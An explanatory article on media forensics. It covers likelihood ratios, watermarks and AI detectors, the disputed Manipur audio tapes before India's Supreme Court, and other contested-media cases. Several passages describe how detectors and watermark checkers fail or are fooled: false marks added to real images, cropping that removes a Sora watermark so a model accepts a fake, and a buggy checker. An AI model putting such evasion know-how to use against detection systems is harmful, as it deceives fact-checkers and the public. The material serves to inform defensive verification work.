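# When forensic experts disagree about whether media is authentic, and how an AI assistant should report it

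## What does a forensic verdict on a photo, video or recording say?

Media forensics is the examination of photographs, video and sound recordings to find out how they were made and whether anyone has changed them since. An examiner is a person or laboratory that does this work. A detector is a program that scores how likely a file is to be AI-generated or manipulated. A verdict is the conclusion that either one reports.

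Contested media are photos, videos and recordings whose authenticity people publicly dispute. Several specialists may assess the same item, and their verdicts sometimes conflict. People also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which can often search the web and process images. To report a disagreement fairly, an assistant has to know what each specialist concluded, which is usually narrower than "real" or "fake".

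### The questions inside "is this real?"

Someone who asks whether a video is real may want to know any of these things:

- Did an AI system generate the file, or part of it?
- Did anyone edit it after capture?
- Is the person seen or heard who people say it is?
- Does it show the event, place and date claimed for it?

An unedited recording of a real person can still be used to support a false claim. Suppose a clip spreads during a flood, with a post saying it shows the mayor turning people away from a shelter. An examiner finds the original recording on the phone and sees no sign of generation or editing. The face and voice are the mayor's. But the recording was made during an emergency drill two years earlier, and the people at the door were volunteers playing a part.

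A finding that AI was used on a file can be true of an honest photo. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a study of evidence before the International Criminal Court, Dashti (2026) notes that ordinary smartphones may use AI to enhance a picture without producing anything deceptive.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) writes consensus guidance for forensic practitioners. Its *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) assigns questions such as "What happened?" and "Where is the scene depicted?" to image content analysis, which it treats as separate from authentication. So an examiner can call a photograph authentic without judging whether its caption is accurate. To detect a staged scene, examiners may need help from investigators who know the place, because the file itself may show nothing wrong.

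The word "deepfake" covers only some of these cases. *Deepest Fakes*, a law review article (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026), describes a deepfake as fake at two levels, because it portrays events that never happened and deceptively looks like something a camera recorded. The mayor's clip is not fake at either level.

### What examiners look at

A digital camera leaves traces at each step from lens to file. The sensor has its own pattern of noise, software reconstructs full colour from a grid of red, green and blue samples, and compression may divide the picture into small blocks. Falsifying the finished image usually adds further traces, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Deep-Learning-Based Methods for Image Forensics*. The sensor's noise pattern can also tie a picture to one device. A laboratory takes test shots with a suspect's phone and measures how well their noise matches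 the disputed image's. Generated images come instead from a model that learned to make pictures by removing noise from noisy ones. In PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025), the image-forensics specialist Hany Farid describes an early check of whether the leftover noise looks like a camera's or a generator's.

Other tests check the geometry of the scene. American Scientist's *How to Detect Faked Photos* explains one using railway tracks, which run parallel on the ground but converge in a photograph towards a single vanishing point. Any other line parallel to the rails must converge on that point too. If the edge of a platform doesn't, somebody may have pasted it in. Shadows can be checked against the light source in a similar way. Examiners prefer to find several such faults together. In a worked example from SWGDE, one part of a picture has compression blocks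 that the rest lacks, and its lighting, scale and depth of field are also wrong.

Voice comparison compares a disputed recording with recordings known to come from the supposed speaker. In its 2026 guidance for all forensic disciplines in England and Wales, *Forensic science activities*, the Forensic Science Regulator asks anyone comparing a trace with its supposed source to allow for variation between sources and within a single source. A person's voice, for example, changes when they are tired or shouting. The weight of a close similarity also depends on the rival explanation. It may count heavily against the idea that someone else was speaking, but hardly at all against the idea that the voice was cloned, because a clone is designed to sound like its target.

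Detectors are trained on large collections of real and generated files and return a score for each new file. Dashti warns against reading the score as a calibrated probability that the file is fake, because it varies with compression, the chosen cut-off, and whether the training data included files from that kind of generator.

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what happened to it afterwards. It can include the original camera file with its metadata and a log of who has held the file. AI-generated media can also carry Content Credentials or an invisible watermark. Content Credentials, which follow an open standard called C2PA, attach a signed statement of origin and edits to a file, and the signature becomes invalid if anyone alters the statement. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that a generator writes into the pixels or sound for software to detect later. *Media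 Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of these methods, stresses that valid credentials do not prove the content true. How much to trust the credentials depends on who signed them.

Outside corroboration means comparing the file with other evidence, such as other footage of the same moment, satellite images, weather records, witness accounts and the actual buildings seen in the background. This is the main way to answer the question about event, place and date. Diamantis and colleagues expect it to become more important. They imagine fakes that match authentic media in every respect, and argue that courts would then rely on context, as they have long done with spoken testimony, which was always easy to falsify.

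### How far a finding should move anyone

Few of these findings settle a case alone, so examiners need a way to express how strongly each one supports a hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the findings are if one hypothesis is true than if the alternative is. If an examiner finds mismatched shadows, and judges that they appear in 30 of every 100 composite photos and 1 of every 100 untouched ones, the likelihood ratio is 30 in favour of a composite.

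That does not make the photo 30 times more likely to be a composite than not. To get there one needs a prior, the probability given to the hypothesis before counting the forensic findings. With both expressed as odds, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A viewer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the photo was a composite starts from odds of 1 to 9. The examiner's finding multiplies those odds by 30, giving 30 to 9, or a probability of about 77 per cent. A second viewer accepts the finding just as fully, but starts at 1 in 1,000 because the photo comes from an agency with a long clean record, and ends at about 3 per cent.

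People often mistake the likelihood ratio for the odds that the hypothesis is true, an error called the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator supplies standard wording for reports to prevent this. How likely the hypothesis is to be true depends on all the evidence in the case, and the Regulator leaves that judgement to the court.

### Found and missing watermarks

In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) tested OpenAI's checker for SynthID, a watermark that Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI adopted in spring 2026. The checker found the watermark in 36 of 200 images from OpenAI's generator GPT-Image-2 and in none of 200 ordinary photographs.

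There were no false alarms in 200 photographs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 1.83 per cent. Even at that rate, finding the mark gives a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of the image being generated. If the rate is nearer 0.1 per cent, the setting at which Google tested a partner version of SynthID, the ratio is about 180. A missing mark is much weaker evidence. The mark was missing from 164 of the 200 generated images and from all the photographs, which gives a ratio of 0.82. Someone who thought an image had a 50 per cent chance of being generated would lower that to 45 per cent after finding no mark.

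The 18 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of today's rate, because Ali sampled images posted to X during the week OpenAI was introducing the mark. None of the images posted before 25 April 2026 had it, but 36 of the 55 posted from that day on did. For the later images, a missing mark has a likelihood ratio of about 0.35, which is some evidence against the hypothesis that this particular generator made the picture, but not against the use of other generators. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checker, warns that the tool does not currently detect other companies' output and that editing can degrade the mark on images made with OpenAI's tools. A "not detected" result is therefore best treated as an absence of evidence.

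Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* is worded more loosely. It says that a missing SynthID mark means Google's AI did not create or edit the file, but further down it says that many alterations can make the mark undetectable. A missing mark therefore does not rule out Google's AI.

Signed metadata is lost even more easily. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. None of the images in Ali's sample had C2PA metadata, because X strips it on upload, so its absence was not evidence for or against their authenticity. Dashti regards missing credentials as ordinarily neutral, unless there is reason to think that the file should have had them or that someone removed them.

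A found mark shows only that one company's tool made or edited some part of the file, possibly just the sky. Young and colleagues also describe attacks that add a false mark to an authentic picture to make it look synthetic. Checkers can malfunction too. In *Warning*, a notice from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) reported that when users uploaded a second file in a chat, Gemini kept repeating its result for the first. Google fixed this in July 2026. Schenk still regards a found mark as a very strong indicator when the checker works, and the numbers above support this view.

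An intact chain of custody doesn't prove that a file is authentic, though people may take it as proof. Investigators log everyone who has handled the file and compute a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anything in the file does. A matching hash shows that today's copy is the one they collected. As Dashti points out, it cannot show that the file was authentic when someone first made or uploaded it. Investigators can have a flawless custody record for a video that was forged before they downloaded it.

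### The forms a verdict takes

Examiners and detectors express their conclusions in several ways, and the differences matter more than they look. The wordings here are invented.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Categorical | "This image is a composite." |
| Probability | "There is a 90 per cent chance that this audio is synthetic." |
| Likelihood ratio | "The findings are about 50 times more probable if this phone took the picture than if another phone did." |
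| Verbal scale | "The findings are much more probable if the recording is unedited than if someone has edited it." |
| Inconclusive | "The material does not allow a conclusion either way." |
| Refusal to examine | "The clip is too short and too compressed for us to examine." |

The Forensic Science Regulator reserves categorical opinions for cases where the expert judges that the findings would be impossible under any of the alternatives considered, and even then wants the remaining uncertainty stated. It is easier to be certain that media has been altered than that it hasn't. An examiner who detects alterations may conclude that an image is not authentic, but according to SWGDE's guidance, nobody can prove that an image was not manipulated, and a thorough examination can at best show that manipulation is unlikely. "We found no signs of editing" is therefore a weaker statement than "nobody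 edited this", and news reports can easily present the first as the second.

Any probability that a file is fake depends on a prior, stated or not, about how likely the file was to be fake before the examiner considered the findings. That is a good reason to be wary of verdicts given as probabilities. SWGDE advises against numerical probabilities without a proper scientific foundation. Under the European guideline presented in NIST's *Communicating forensic findings*, examiners assess the value of the findings rather than the competing propositions.

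The Regulator prefers a calculated likelihood ratio wherever the data allow one. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives the example of fibres that lend 50 times more support to one account of where something happened than to another, and notes that an expert can also give a range, such as 10 to 100. When the data are too thin for a calculation, experts use words instead. On the Regulator's scale, findings are "slightly more probable" under one hypothesis than another for ratios of about 3 to 10, "more probable" up to 100, "much more probable" up to 1,000 and "very much more probable" up to 10,000. The words sound milder than the numbers (a ratio of 90 is only "more probable"), and the Regulator does not allow a phrase to be converted back into a number.

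An inconclusive verdict is probably the easiest to misread. It means that the findings would be about as probable if the file were fake as if it were real (a likelihood ratio near 1), not that the file is as likely to be fake as real. The verdict therefore gives nobody a reason to change their prior estimate, so a viewer who put the chance of a fake at 2 per cent should still put it at 2 per cent. SWGDE wants examiners to document and report an inability to form an opinion just as they would an opinion. A refusal to examine is even less informative, because there are no findings to weigh. Examiners can refuse simply because there are too few images or the images are of poor quality.

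How far a reader can rely on any of these statements depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. If an examiner is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the files they call 90 per cent likely to be genuine will be genuine. In Ali's test, one open-source detector tended to score generated images higher than real photographs, but it flagged only 150 of 2,000 generated images because most scored below its cut-off. Its scores separated the two groups to some extent but were poorly calibrated.

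The Regulator recommends proficiency tests for human experts in which the organisers know the correct answers and, if possible, the examiners don't know they are being tested. It admits that such tests are difficult to run. Examiners who have only their own experience to rely on must say so in their reports and add that other experts are likely to reach a different conclusion.

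## What does a dispute between forensic experts look like?

Three laboratories have produced at least five forensic reports on a secret recording from Manipur, a state in north-eastern India. The reports disagree about less than the headlines suggest.

Fighting broke out in Manipur in May 2023 between the Meitei majority and the Kuki-Zo communities. It has killed at least 260 people and driven more than 59,000 from their homes, according to Scroll's *SC directs forensic examination of full audio clip* (2026). In August 2024 the news site The Wire published parts of a recording that its sources said they had made at official premises of N. Biren Singh, then the state's chief minister. The speaker, said to be Singh, takes credit for how the conflict started and talks of shielding people who had looted police armouries. The state government called the audio "doctored", though The Wire noted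 that the government offered no proof.

### The Truth Labs report

The Kuki Organisation for Human Rights Trust asked the Supreme Court of India to order an independent investigation. In November 2024 the court told the Trust to file material on the clip's authenticity first (*Kuki Organization for Human Rights Trust versus Union of India*, 2024). The Trust's lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, went to Truth Labs, a private non-profit laboratory in Hyderabad founded by retired directors of government forensic laboratories.

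Truth Labs worked from two pen drives. One held a main recording (Q1) and three excerpts from it (Q2 to Q4), according to The News Minute's *Manipur violence* (2025). For comparison, the laboratory had samples of Singh speaking in public, including a press conference and an interview taken from YouTube.

Newsreel Asia's *Analysis of Independent Forensic Report on ‘Manipur Tapes’* (2025) describes how the examiners first looked for editing. They checked the file headers, where editing can leave repeated or missing elements, and listened for stops and restarts. They also searched the waveform and the spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies over time) for gaps and mismatched sections. They found no abrupt changes, and they attributed variations in the background noise to somebody moving the recorder. In their report, as quoted in The Hills Journal's *Truth Labs Confirms 93% Certainty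 of Manipur CM Biren Singh's Leaked Audiotapes* (2025), they called the audio "a continuous recording".

For the voice comparison, they took about 20 words that occurred in both the excerpts and the samples and compared the vowels and how pitch and loudness rose and fell. In January 2025 they concluded that the speaker was the same "with high probability". They put that probability at 93 per cent and gave a likelihood ratio of 13.28.

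### What the 93 per cent assumes

Those two figures express the same result. If the probability of a single speaker is 93 per cent, the probability of two speakers is 7 per cent, and 0.93 divided by 0.07 is 13.28 (13.29 with rounding). Dividing the two probabilities gives the posterior odds, which equal the likelihood ratio only when the prior odds are even. So the 93 per cent figure depends on the assumption that Singh was as likely as not to be the speaker before anyone compared the voices.

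Nothing in a voice comparison can justify that starting point. The same ratio of 13.28 leads people with other priors to quite different conclusions:

| Probability that Singh is the speaker, before the comparison | After it |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 99 per cent |

Which row fits depends on evidence from outside the laboratory. Someone who believes the source's account of recording at Singh's premises might start above 50 per cent, while someone who suspects a hoax would start far lower. On the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, a ratio of 13 corresponds only to "more probable", which is much milder than the wording Truth Labs chose.

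Lawyers and reporters later spoke of a "93 per cent match", as if 93 per cent of the voice's features had agreed. Newsreel Asia made a subtler mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy in reverse. It took the figure to mean that, if the voices came from different people, there would be "only a 7% chance" of so much similarity. But the 7 per cent is the chance that the voices came from different people, given the similarity, if same and different speakers were equally likely before the comparison.

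The chance that the speakers are different depends on the prior. Someone who started with a 10 per cent chance that they were the same man would still have about a 40 per cent chance of different speakers after the comparison, even though how often two men sound alike has not changed. The ratio of 13.28 means only that this much similarity is 13.28 times as common when a man is compared with himself as when he is compared with another man. If it turned up in 93 per cent of same-man comparisons, it would turn up in 7 per cent of comparisons between different men. If it turned up in 50 per cent of same-man comparisons, the figure for different men would be just under 4 per cent.

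There is also some reason to doubt the likelihood ratio of 13.28. According to Newsreel Asia, the examiners got 93 per cent from a chi-square test and then derived the ratio from that, which reverses the proper order. A chi-square test measures how far observed counts depart from expected ones, and doesn't on its own give the probability that two recordings share a speaker.

And like any voice comparison, this one could do little to exclude a clone of Singh's voice.

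### Guwahati and Gandhinagar

In February 2025 the court asked the Central Forensic Science Laboratory (CFSL) in Guwahati, a government body, for a report. The judges were unhappy with the report they received in May and asked for another. On 19 August, The Wire (2025) recounts, they complained that the laboratory was trying to authenticate the clips when they had asked it only to compare two voices. "The entire exercise seems to be misdirected," they told the government's lawyer. Six days later they saw the questionnaire sent to the laboratory, and it did include the voice comparison. The laboratory had returned "no clear finding" on that comparison, according to the Supreme Court of India's order of 25 August 2025.

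That order referred the clips to the National Forensic Sciences University (NFSU) laboratory in Gandhinagar, Gujarat. The judges asked whether anyone had modified, edited or tampered with the clips, and whether the voice matched the known recordings, "so as to give a clear finding that it is the same person". The second question is worded almost as a request for a yes, and for more certainty than a voice comparison can usually provide.

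NFSU answered only the first in its report of 10 October 2025. LiveLaw's *Manipur Audio Tapes Tampered, Can't Say If Voice Matches* (2025) records the conclusions, which a judge read aloud in November. Four exhibits showed signs of modification and tampering. They were not the original source recording and were "not scientifically fit for forensic voice comparison", so the laboratory gave no opinion on whether the speakers were similar.

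The Trust replied that NFSU had never received the recording that Truth Labs analysed. According to its affidavit, summarised in Maktoob Media's *Kuki rights group*, the Manipur police had forwarded four excerpts lasting 0:30, 1:28, 0:36 and 1:47, a total of 4 minutes 21 seconds, or about 9 per cent of the 48-minute 46-second recording. The government's lawyer blamed the Trust, telling the court that the state had received the full recording only after a hearing on 15 December 2025 (Newsreel Asia, 2026). Bhushan said it had been available since the Trust filed the case.

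The affidavit also pointed out that NFSU had judged the comparison samples to be altered as well. These were recordings of Singh from Doordarshan, India's public broadcaster, and nobody disputed that the voice in them was Singh's. The Trust described them as original broadcast masters. If they were, NFSU's method had produced a false positive. If the broadcaster or the police had compressed or converted the files in some ordinary way, NFSU was right about them, but "altered" then includes processing that has nothing to do with deception. In both cases, a finding of "altered" is weaker evidence of fakery than it sounds.

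### The longer recordings

In January 2026 the Supreme Court of India ordered NFSU to answer the same two questions about the entire 48 minutes. The university reported on 30 March that the clip was an edited, truncated part of a longer recording. It could not settle conclusively whether the clip was authentic or whose voice it contained, but it found no deepfake or AI-based editing, according to Yadav's *Manipur violence*, a court report for the legal news site Bar and Bench. That last finding bears directly on whether the voice could have been cloned, and readers could easily miss it under a headline about tampering. The Trust's affidavit had said that the October report called the clips "tampered" or "AI-generated", so anyone relying only on that summary would have misunderstood NFSU's eventual conclusions.

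At the hearing on 6 April, Bhushan agreed that the clip was edited. He said that one of the people at the meeting had recorded it on his phone and then cut out his own voice to protect himself, which shortened the recording from 54 minutes to 48. In its order that day, the Supreme Court of India therefore treated the modification as "an admitted fact". The court also asked why NFSU could not at least compare the untampered portions, and whether the university stood by what it had said about the Doordarshan samples. The judges were losing patience with the laboratory. Justice Sanjay Kumar, who in November had described it as "supposed to be the premier forensic lab", remarked at the April hearing that its report repeatedly called a pen drive a "pandrive", according to The Wire.

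According to Yadav, the government's lawyer, Aishwarya Bhati, answered on 30 April that in NFSU's opinion there were no untampered portions. She then gave what she described as the university's own language, which included the sentence "Untampered portions cannot be reliably identified." Bhati's summary implies that somebody altered the whole recording, but the sentence she attributed to NFSU means only that its examiners could not tell which parts were intact.

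Bhushan now offered the full recording, not the 54 minutes he had described three weeks earlier. He said it ran for 2 hours 26 minutes and had been copied onto pen drives from the original device. The Supreme Court of India ordered NFSU to compare this first-generation copy with known recordings of Singh, preferably within six weeks. If the copy contains the passage that the 48-minute clip came from, an examiner can compare the two to see whether the cuts removed only the voice of the person recording or also changed the sense of what the other man said.

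NFSU's six-page report is dated 30 July 2026. When the case came back on 7 August, Bhati asked the judges to dismiss it, arguing that forensic examination had shown the recordings to be manipulated and that the longer one also had 41 alterations. That figure has been repeated alongside the NFSU report, but NDTV's *Forensic Report Shows Biren Singh Tapes Were Manipulated* (2026) attributes it to information that Bhati said she had from a doctor at CFSL, a different institution. The count also doesn't show what the alterations were, and 41 cuts in the middle of sentences would be far more damning than 41 traces of a phone's noise suppression, which would mean very little.

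LiveLaw's headline that day, *Biren Singh Audio Clips Manipulated, Says NFSU Analysis* (Bakshi, 2026), attributes the finding of manipulation to the university itself. That may be accurate, but NDTV's account of the hearing contains the government's description of the evidence and doesn't quote the July report or mention any new conclusion about the speaker. The judges ordered copies for both sides and adjourned. As of early December 2026, that hearing appears to be the latest publicly reported step in the case.

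### Where the reports contradict each other

| Report | Material | Edited? | Singh's voice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Labs, January 2025 | Main recording and three excerpts | "Continuous", no abrupt changes | Yes, with high probability |
| Guwahati, 2025 | Audio clips | No finding made public | No clear finding |
| NFSU, October 2025 | Four short clips, according to the Trust | Yes | No opinion |
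| NFSU, March 2026 | 48-minute clip | Yes, but not with AI | Not conclusive |
| NFSU, July 2026 | Full recording | Yes, according to the government's lawyer | No finding made public |

The findings in the third column do contradict each other. Truth Labs found a continuous recording, and NFSU found an edited one. In 2025, the difference in material might have explained this, because cutting short clips out of a longer file can leave traces that the longer file lacks. It could no longer explain it once NFSU had the 48-minute clip and Bhushan had acknowledged the cuts. If Truth Labs had the same version, as the affidavit indicates, its examiners missed several minutes of deletions.

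The findings in the last column do not contradict each other. Truth Labs said the speaker was Singh. The other laboratories gave no opinion or could not reach a conclusion, and none is known to have said that the speaker was somebody else. NFSU's lack of a conclusion is not evidence against Singh being the speaker, so it is no reason to lower the Truth Labs result or to average the two. But NFSU's reason does matter, because it maintains that editing and processing had distorted the speech. If so, any comparison of pitch and vowels made from that speech is weaker evidence than the figure of 13.28 implies, whoever carried it out.

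In April the judges were pressing the question of how much less, and this is where the two laboratories actually disagree. Deleting one man's voice from a conversation should not change the pitch of another man's words, but filtering or re-encoding the whole file might. Another report that only repeats "tampered" will not resolve the disagreement.

The recording could be edited and still be Singh's voice, so the editing also doesn't settle whether he said these things, which is what most people want to know. Cuts can make a speaker seem to say something they didn't, and Bhushan, who says the context is clear, is an advocate. But the only cuts anyone has explained publicly removed the voice of the person holding the phone.

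### Two other disputes

An earlier, smaller dispute of this kind began in India in April 2023, when an opposition politician in Tamil Nadu released two short recordings said to be of Palanivel Thiagarajan, then the state's finance minister. In the first, the speaker accuses people in his own party of amassing a fortune. Thiagarajan said the recordings were fabricated. The news site Rest of World had several teams of specialists test them. WITNESS's *Deepfake Rapid Response Force*, the web page of a scheme that connects journalists with forensic experts, includes the tests among its case studies. The specialists accepted the second clip as authentic but reached no agreed conclusion about the first, which was noisier, so no single verdict covers both recordings.

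The other case depended on access to an original file. In November 2012 the Swedish photographer Paul Hansen took a picture of men carrying two dead children through an alley in Gaza City. It won the World Press Photo of the Year award. In May 2013 the forensic analyst Neal Krawetz, who had only published copies to work from, argued that it was a composite. He relied partly on error level analysis, which re-saves a JPEG and maps how much each area changes, and partly on the metadata, where the editing history seemed to show that several pictures had been combined.

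World Press Photo had independent specialists, including Hany Farid, compare the winning image with the raw file, which holds what the camera's sensor recorded before any processing. Hansen had noticeably lightened some areas and darkened others, but the specialists found no sign of compositing, and everything in the winning image was where it had been in the raw file. Hansen explained that he had developed the same raw file more than once at different brightness levels and layered the results, which accounted for the metadata. Krawetz was right that the final image combined several files, but they were all versions of one photograph.

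The raw file didn't end the argument about taste. Some photographers still thought Hansen had overdone the toning, but no forensic test can determine how much processing a news photograph should have.

### Four kinds of dispute

These cases contain four kinds of dispute, and one item can involve several of them at once.

- Examiners give different answers to the same question. Truth Labs and NFSU did this over whether anyone had edited the Manipur clip, and Krawetz and the World Press Photo specialists did it over whether Hansen's picture was a composite. Somebody has to be wrong. In both cases new information about how the file came to be did more to show who it was than another test of the same copy would have done.
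- Examiners answer different questions, and other people treat the answers as rivals. "Somebody edited this clip" does not contradict "this is Singh's voice", although lawyers on the two sides have used them against each other for more than a year.
- One examiner reaches a verdict and another finds the material inconclusive or declines to give an opinion. That is the position on the Manipur speaker. What needs checking is whether the first examiner had better material or was simply willing to conclude more from poor material.
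- The examiners agree, and a person with a stake in the outcome denies what they found. Thiagarajan's second clip belongs here. It is a dispute between a politician and the specialists, and anyone who reports that "experts disagree" about that clip has invented a disagreement.

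## Why do examiners and detection tools reach different verdicts?

Detectors often disagree about the same file. *AgentFoX* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran four image detectors on samples from seven public datasets, and their predictions were inconsistent on 43.1 per cent of the samples. Each detector responds to its own kind of cue, such as traces left when software reconstructs an image, anomalies in the image's frequencies, or objects that make no sense together. The detectors were also trained on different images.

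Fairly accurate detectors can split that often. Four detectors that are each right 87 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will split on about 43 per cent of files, because it takes only one mistake to prevent a unanimous verdict. Real detectors make some of the same mistakes, so they split less often than this at the same accuracy. These four are therefore probably less than 87 per cent accurate on average.

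In real disputes the specialists may not even have the same file.

### Different copies and excerpts

A viral image in Mexico appeared to show President López Obrador with the drug trafficker El Chapo. It existed in two versions, one thought to be the original and the other a manipulated copy. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) reports that public detection tools gave conflicting and inconclusive results for the pair, and that more advanced tools later resolved the question with high confidence. Two people who examine different versions of a picture can reach opposite verdicts about "the photo" and both be correct.

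Cropping an image can also change the verdict. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detection systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. For 126 of the fakes, it compared results on the file as posted, with its caption or other surroundings, and on a crop of the picture alone. After cropping, conventional visual detectors caught an average of 5 percentage points more of these fakes, while general-purpose AI models caught about 13 points fewer. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected a post about a train because of a watermark from OpenAI's video generator Sora, but accepted the crop, which no longer had the watermark, as plausible news footage.

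An audio excerpt can hide cloned speech among genuine speech or isolate it. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, asked a practising forensic voice examiner to compare 20 Czech recordings with genuine samples of the same speakers. Some recordings combined three genuine sentences with one cloned sentence. The examiner did not flag synthesis in three of the four such recordings where the clone came from ElevenLabs, a commercial service. A likelihood ratio for the whole recording can stay high because the genuine sentences dilute the cloned one. An examiner who received only the cloned sentence might reach a different conclusion.

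Compression and re-recording remove the traces that examiners need. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran that WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force received in June 2025. The clip was a recording of CCTV footage playing on a monitor. An alleged WhatsApp conversation involving Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, also reached the experts as a recording of the leak playing on another device. Low resolution alone prevented a conclusive result on a video of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky apparently making an obscene gesture during peace talks. Someone with an earlier copy of any of these files may be able to reach a verdict that the Force could not.

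### Material the detector was not built for

A detector can fail on material unlike its training data. Some tools did not support Khmer, so they could not analyse a recording leaked in Cambodia that allegedly contained a former prime minister ordering an assassination. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, reports that detection models failed on a walkie-talkie transmission in Sudan because radio speech often sits at different frequencies from the speech in their training data. For a video of a former president of Ghana, the Force's experts warned that compression combined with darker skin might make the tools' results inaccurate.

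Language limits human examiners too. Several of the Force's experts said that when they didn't speak the local language, they had to rely entirely on the tools and could not spot false positives or negatives. But a native Spanish-speaking linguist recognised speech rhythms and grammatical features that helped confirm one supposed Morales recording was authentic. Two examiners with the same software could easily have disagreed about that recording if only one of them spoke Spanish.

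Many detectors analyse faces, which makes them ineffective for footage of explosions, fires and night-time operations. Wojciak and anlen give the Borhan Street clip and a video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison as examples. If one of these detectors returns "no manipulation found" for an explosion, that may mean only that there was no face to analyse.

Detectors also differ in which generators they can recognise. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) tested three free classifiers on images from several sources. DecopyAI caught all ten images from the generator StyleGAN3 but only one of ten from StarGAN2. Bitmind caught four of each. All three classifiers missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial avatar service, so a user who checked a HeyGen image with all three would have got the same wrong answer each time.

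General-purpose models can use facts that aren't in the file. Kimi K3 flagged a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, citing odd letters and flames and the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the picture because the lighting and terrain looked consistent with a real fire.

### Harmless edits that look like tampering

In Georgia, a detector labelled a video AI-manipulated. The video was evidence in a case against protesters, and someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a key area. The Force's experts recognised both changes as standard editing to highlight what mattered to the case. Anyone who reported only the detector's output would have told the public that the evidence was fake.

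Forensic analysis tools seem especially prone to this. They produce maps of compression, noise or repeated patterns that an investigator has to interpret. In one of the false alarms that Rettinger and colleagues examined, several of the maps highlighted the same brightly coloured object against a contrasting background, though nobody had manipulated the photograph.

Two investigators experienced in police image analysis tested three such tools on 100 images and the three classifiers on another 150. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the likelihood ratio in favour of a fake when the tool flags an image.

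| Tool | Type | Fakes flagged | Genuine images flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | Forensic analysis | 83% | 30% | 2.8 |
| FotoForensics | Forensic analysis | 84% | 43% | 1.9 |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic analysis | 87% | 62% | 1.4 |
| FaceOnLive | Classifier | 70% | 8% | 8 |
| Bitmind | Classifier | 52% | 8% | 6 |
| DecopyAI | Classifier | 48% | 7% | 7 |

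A flag from InVID & WeVerify is very weak evidence that an image is fake. A flag from FotoForensics is only slightly stronger evidence, and that tool relies mainly on error level analysis, the technique Krawetz used against Hansen's photograph. The classifiers raise far fewer false alarms than these two tools but miss many more fakes, so a journalist who tries one tool of each type should expect the results to conflict often.

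The study tested the two groups of tools on different images, though, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the forensic ones. The "genuine" images given to the forensic tools included edited photographs, so some of the false alarms the study counts may have been correct detections of harmless editing. The Doordarshan samples raised the same ambiguity in the Manipur case.

### Where each one draws the line

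Two examiners can notice the same things and report different verdicts because one needs more evidence before committing to an answer. Malinka and colleagues give a clear example. Before the comparison work, two practising examiners listened to the Czech recordings without forensic tools or reference samples, and had to label each sentence genuine or synthetic.

Examiner A labelled all 16 sentences in the genuine recordings correctly but caught only 4 of the 16 in the recordings that ElevenLabs had cloned throughout. Examiner B caught all 16 cloned sentences but called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic. Together, they made 46 errors across all the Czech recordings, and they rated their certainty as low for 44 of those and medium for the other two. The task did not allow them to answer "inconclusive". If it had, much of the disagreement might have disappeared. A laboratory that requires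 a definite answer could create the same kind of disagreement in a real case.

According to anlen and Wojciak, some of the Force's experts declined cases where the file was too poor to give reliable results, such as a video that purportedly showed the president of the Philippines snorting cocaine. A less cautious examiner who accepts such a file may be the only one to give a verdict, which makes that verdict look stronger than it is.

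Detectors vary just as much in how readily they flag media as fake. On the WildAIGC-Bench images, the specialist model FakeVLM flagged about two-thirds of the fakes, but also half of the genuine photographs. PE-518, a visual detector, flagged under 2 per cent of the genuine photographs, but only 23 per cent of the fakes. When these two disagree about a picture, much of the disagreement comes from how readily each one flags images in general.

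Some conflicts arise only because tools report their scores differently. DecopyAI and FaceOnLive give the estimated chance that an image is fake, while Bitmind gives its confidence in its own answer. A score of 95 means "almost certainly fake" from DecopyAI but can mean "almost certainly real" from Bitmind. Someone who compares only the numbers could think the two tools agree when they have reached opposite verdicts.

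### Showing that nothing was altered

Authenticity is harder to show than tampering because an untouched file has no telltale feature. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts confirmed that it was authentic but found it hard to produce evidence for that conclusion. The most persuasive points came from the scene, where anlen lists several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign language interpreter, which together would have been almost impossible to fake.

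Because of this asymmetry, two examiners can both find no signs of manipulation in a file, yet one calls it authentic and the other writes "inconclusive" because a good fake might have left none. Finding no signs establishes even less when the question includes who is speaking. Fact-checkers asked the Force about a leaked call in which a Georgian cleric, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, apparently withdrew his support for protests. Finding no trace of AI would not have ruled out a human impersonator.

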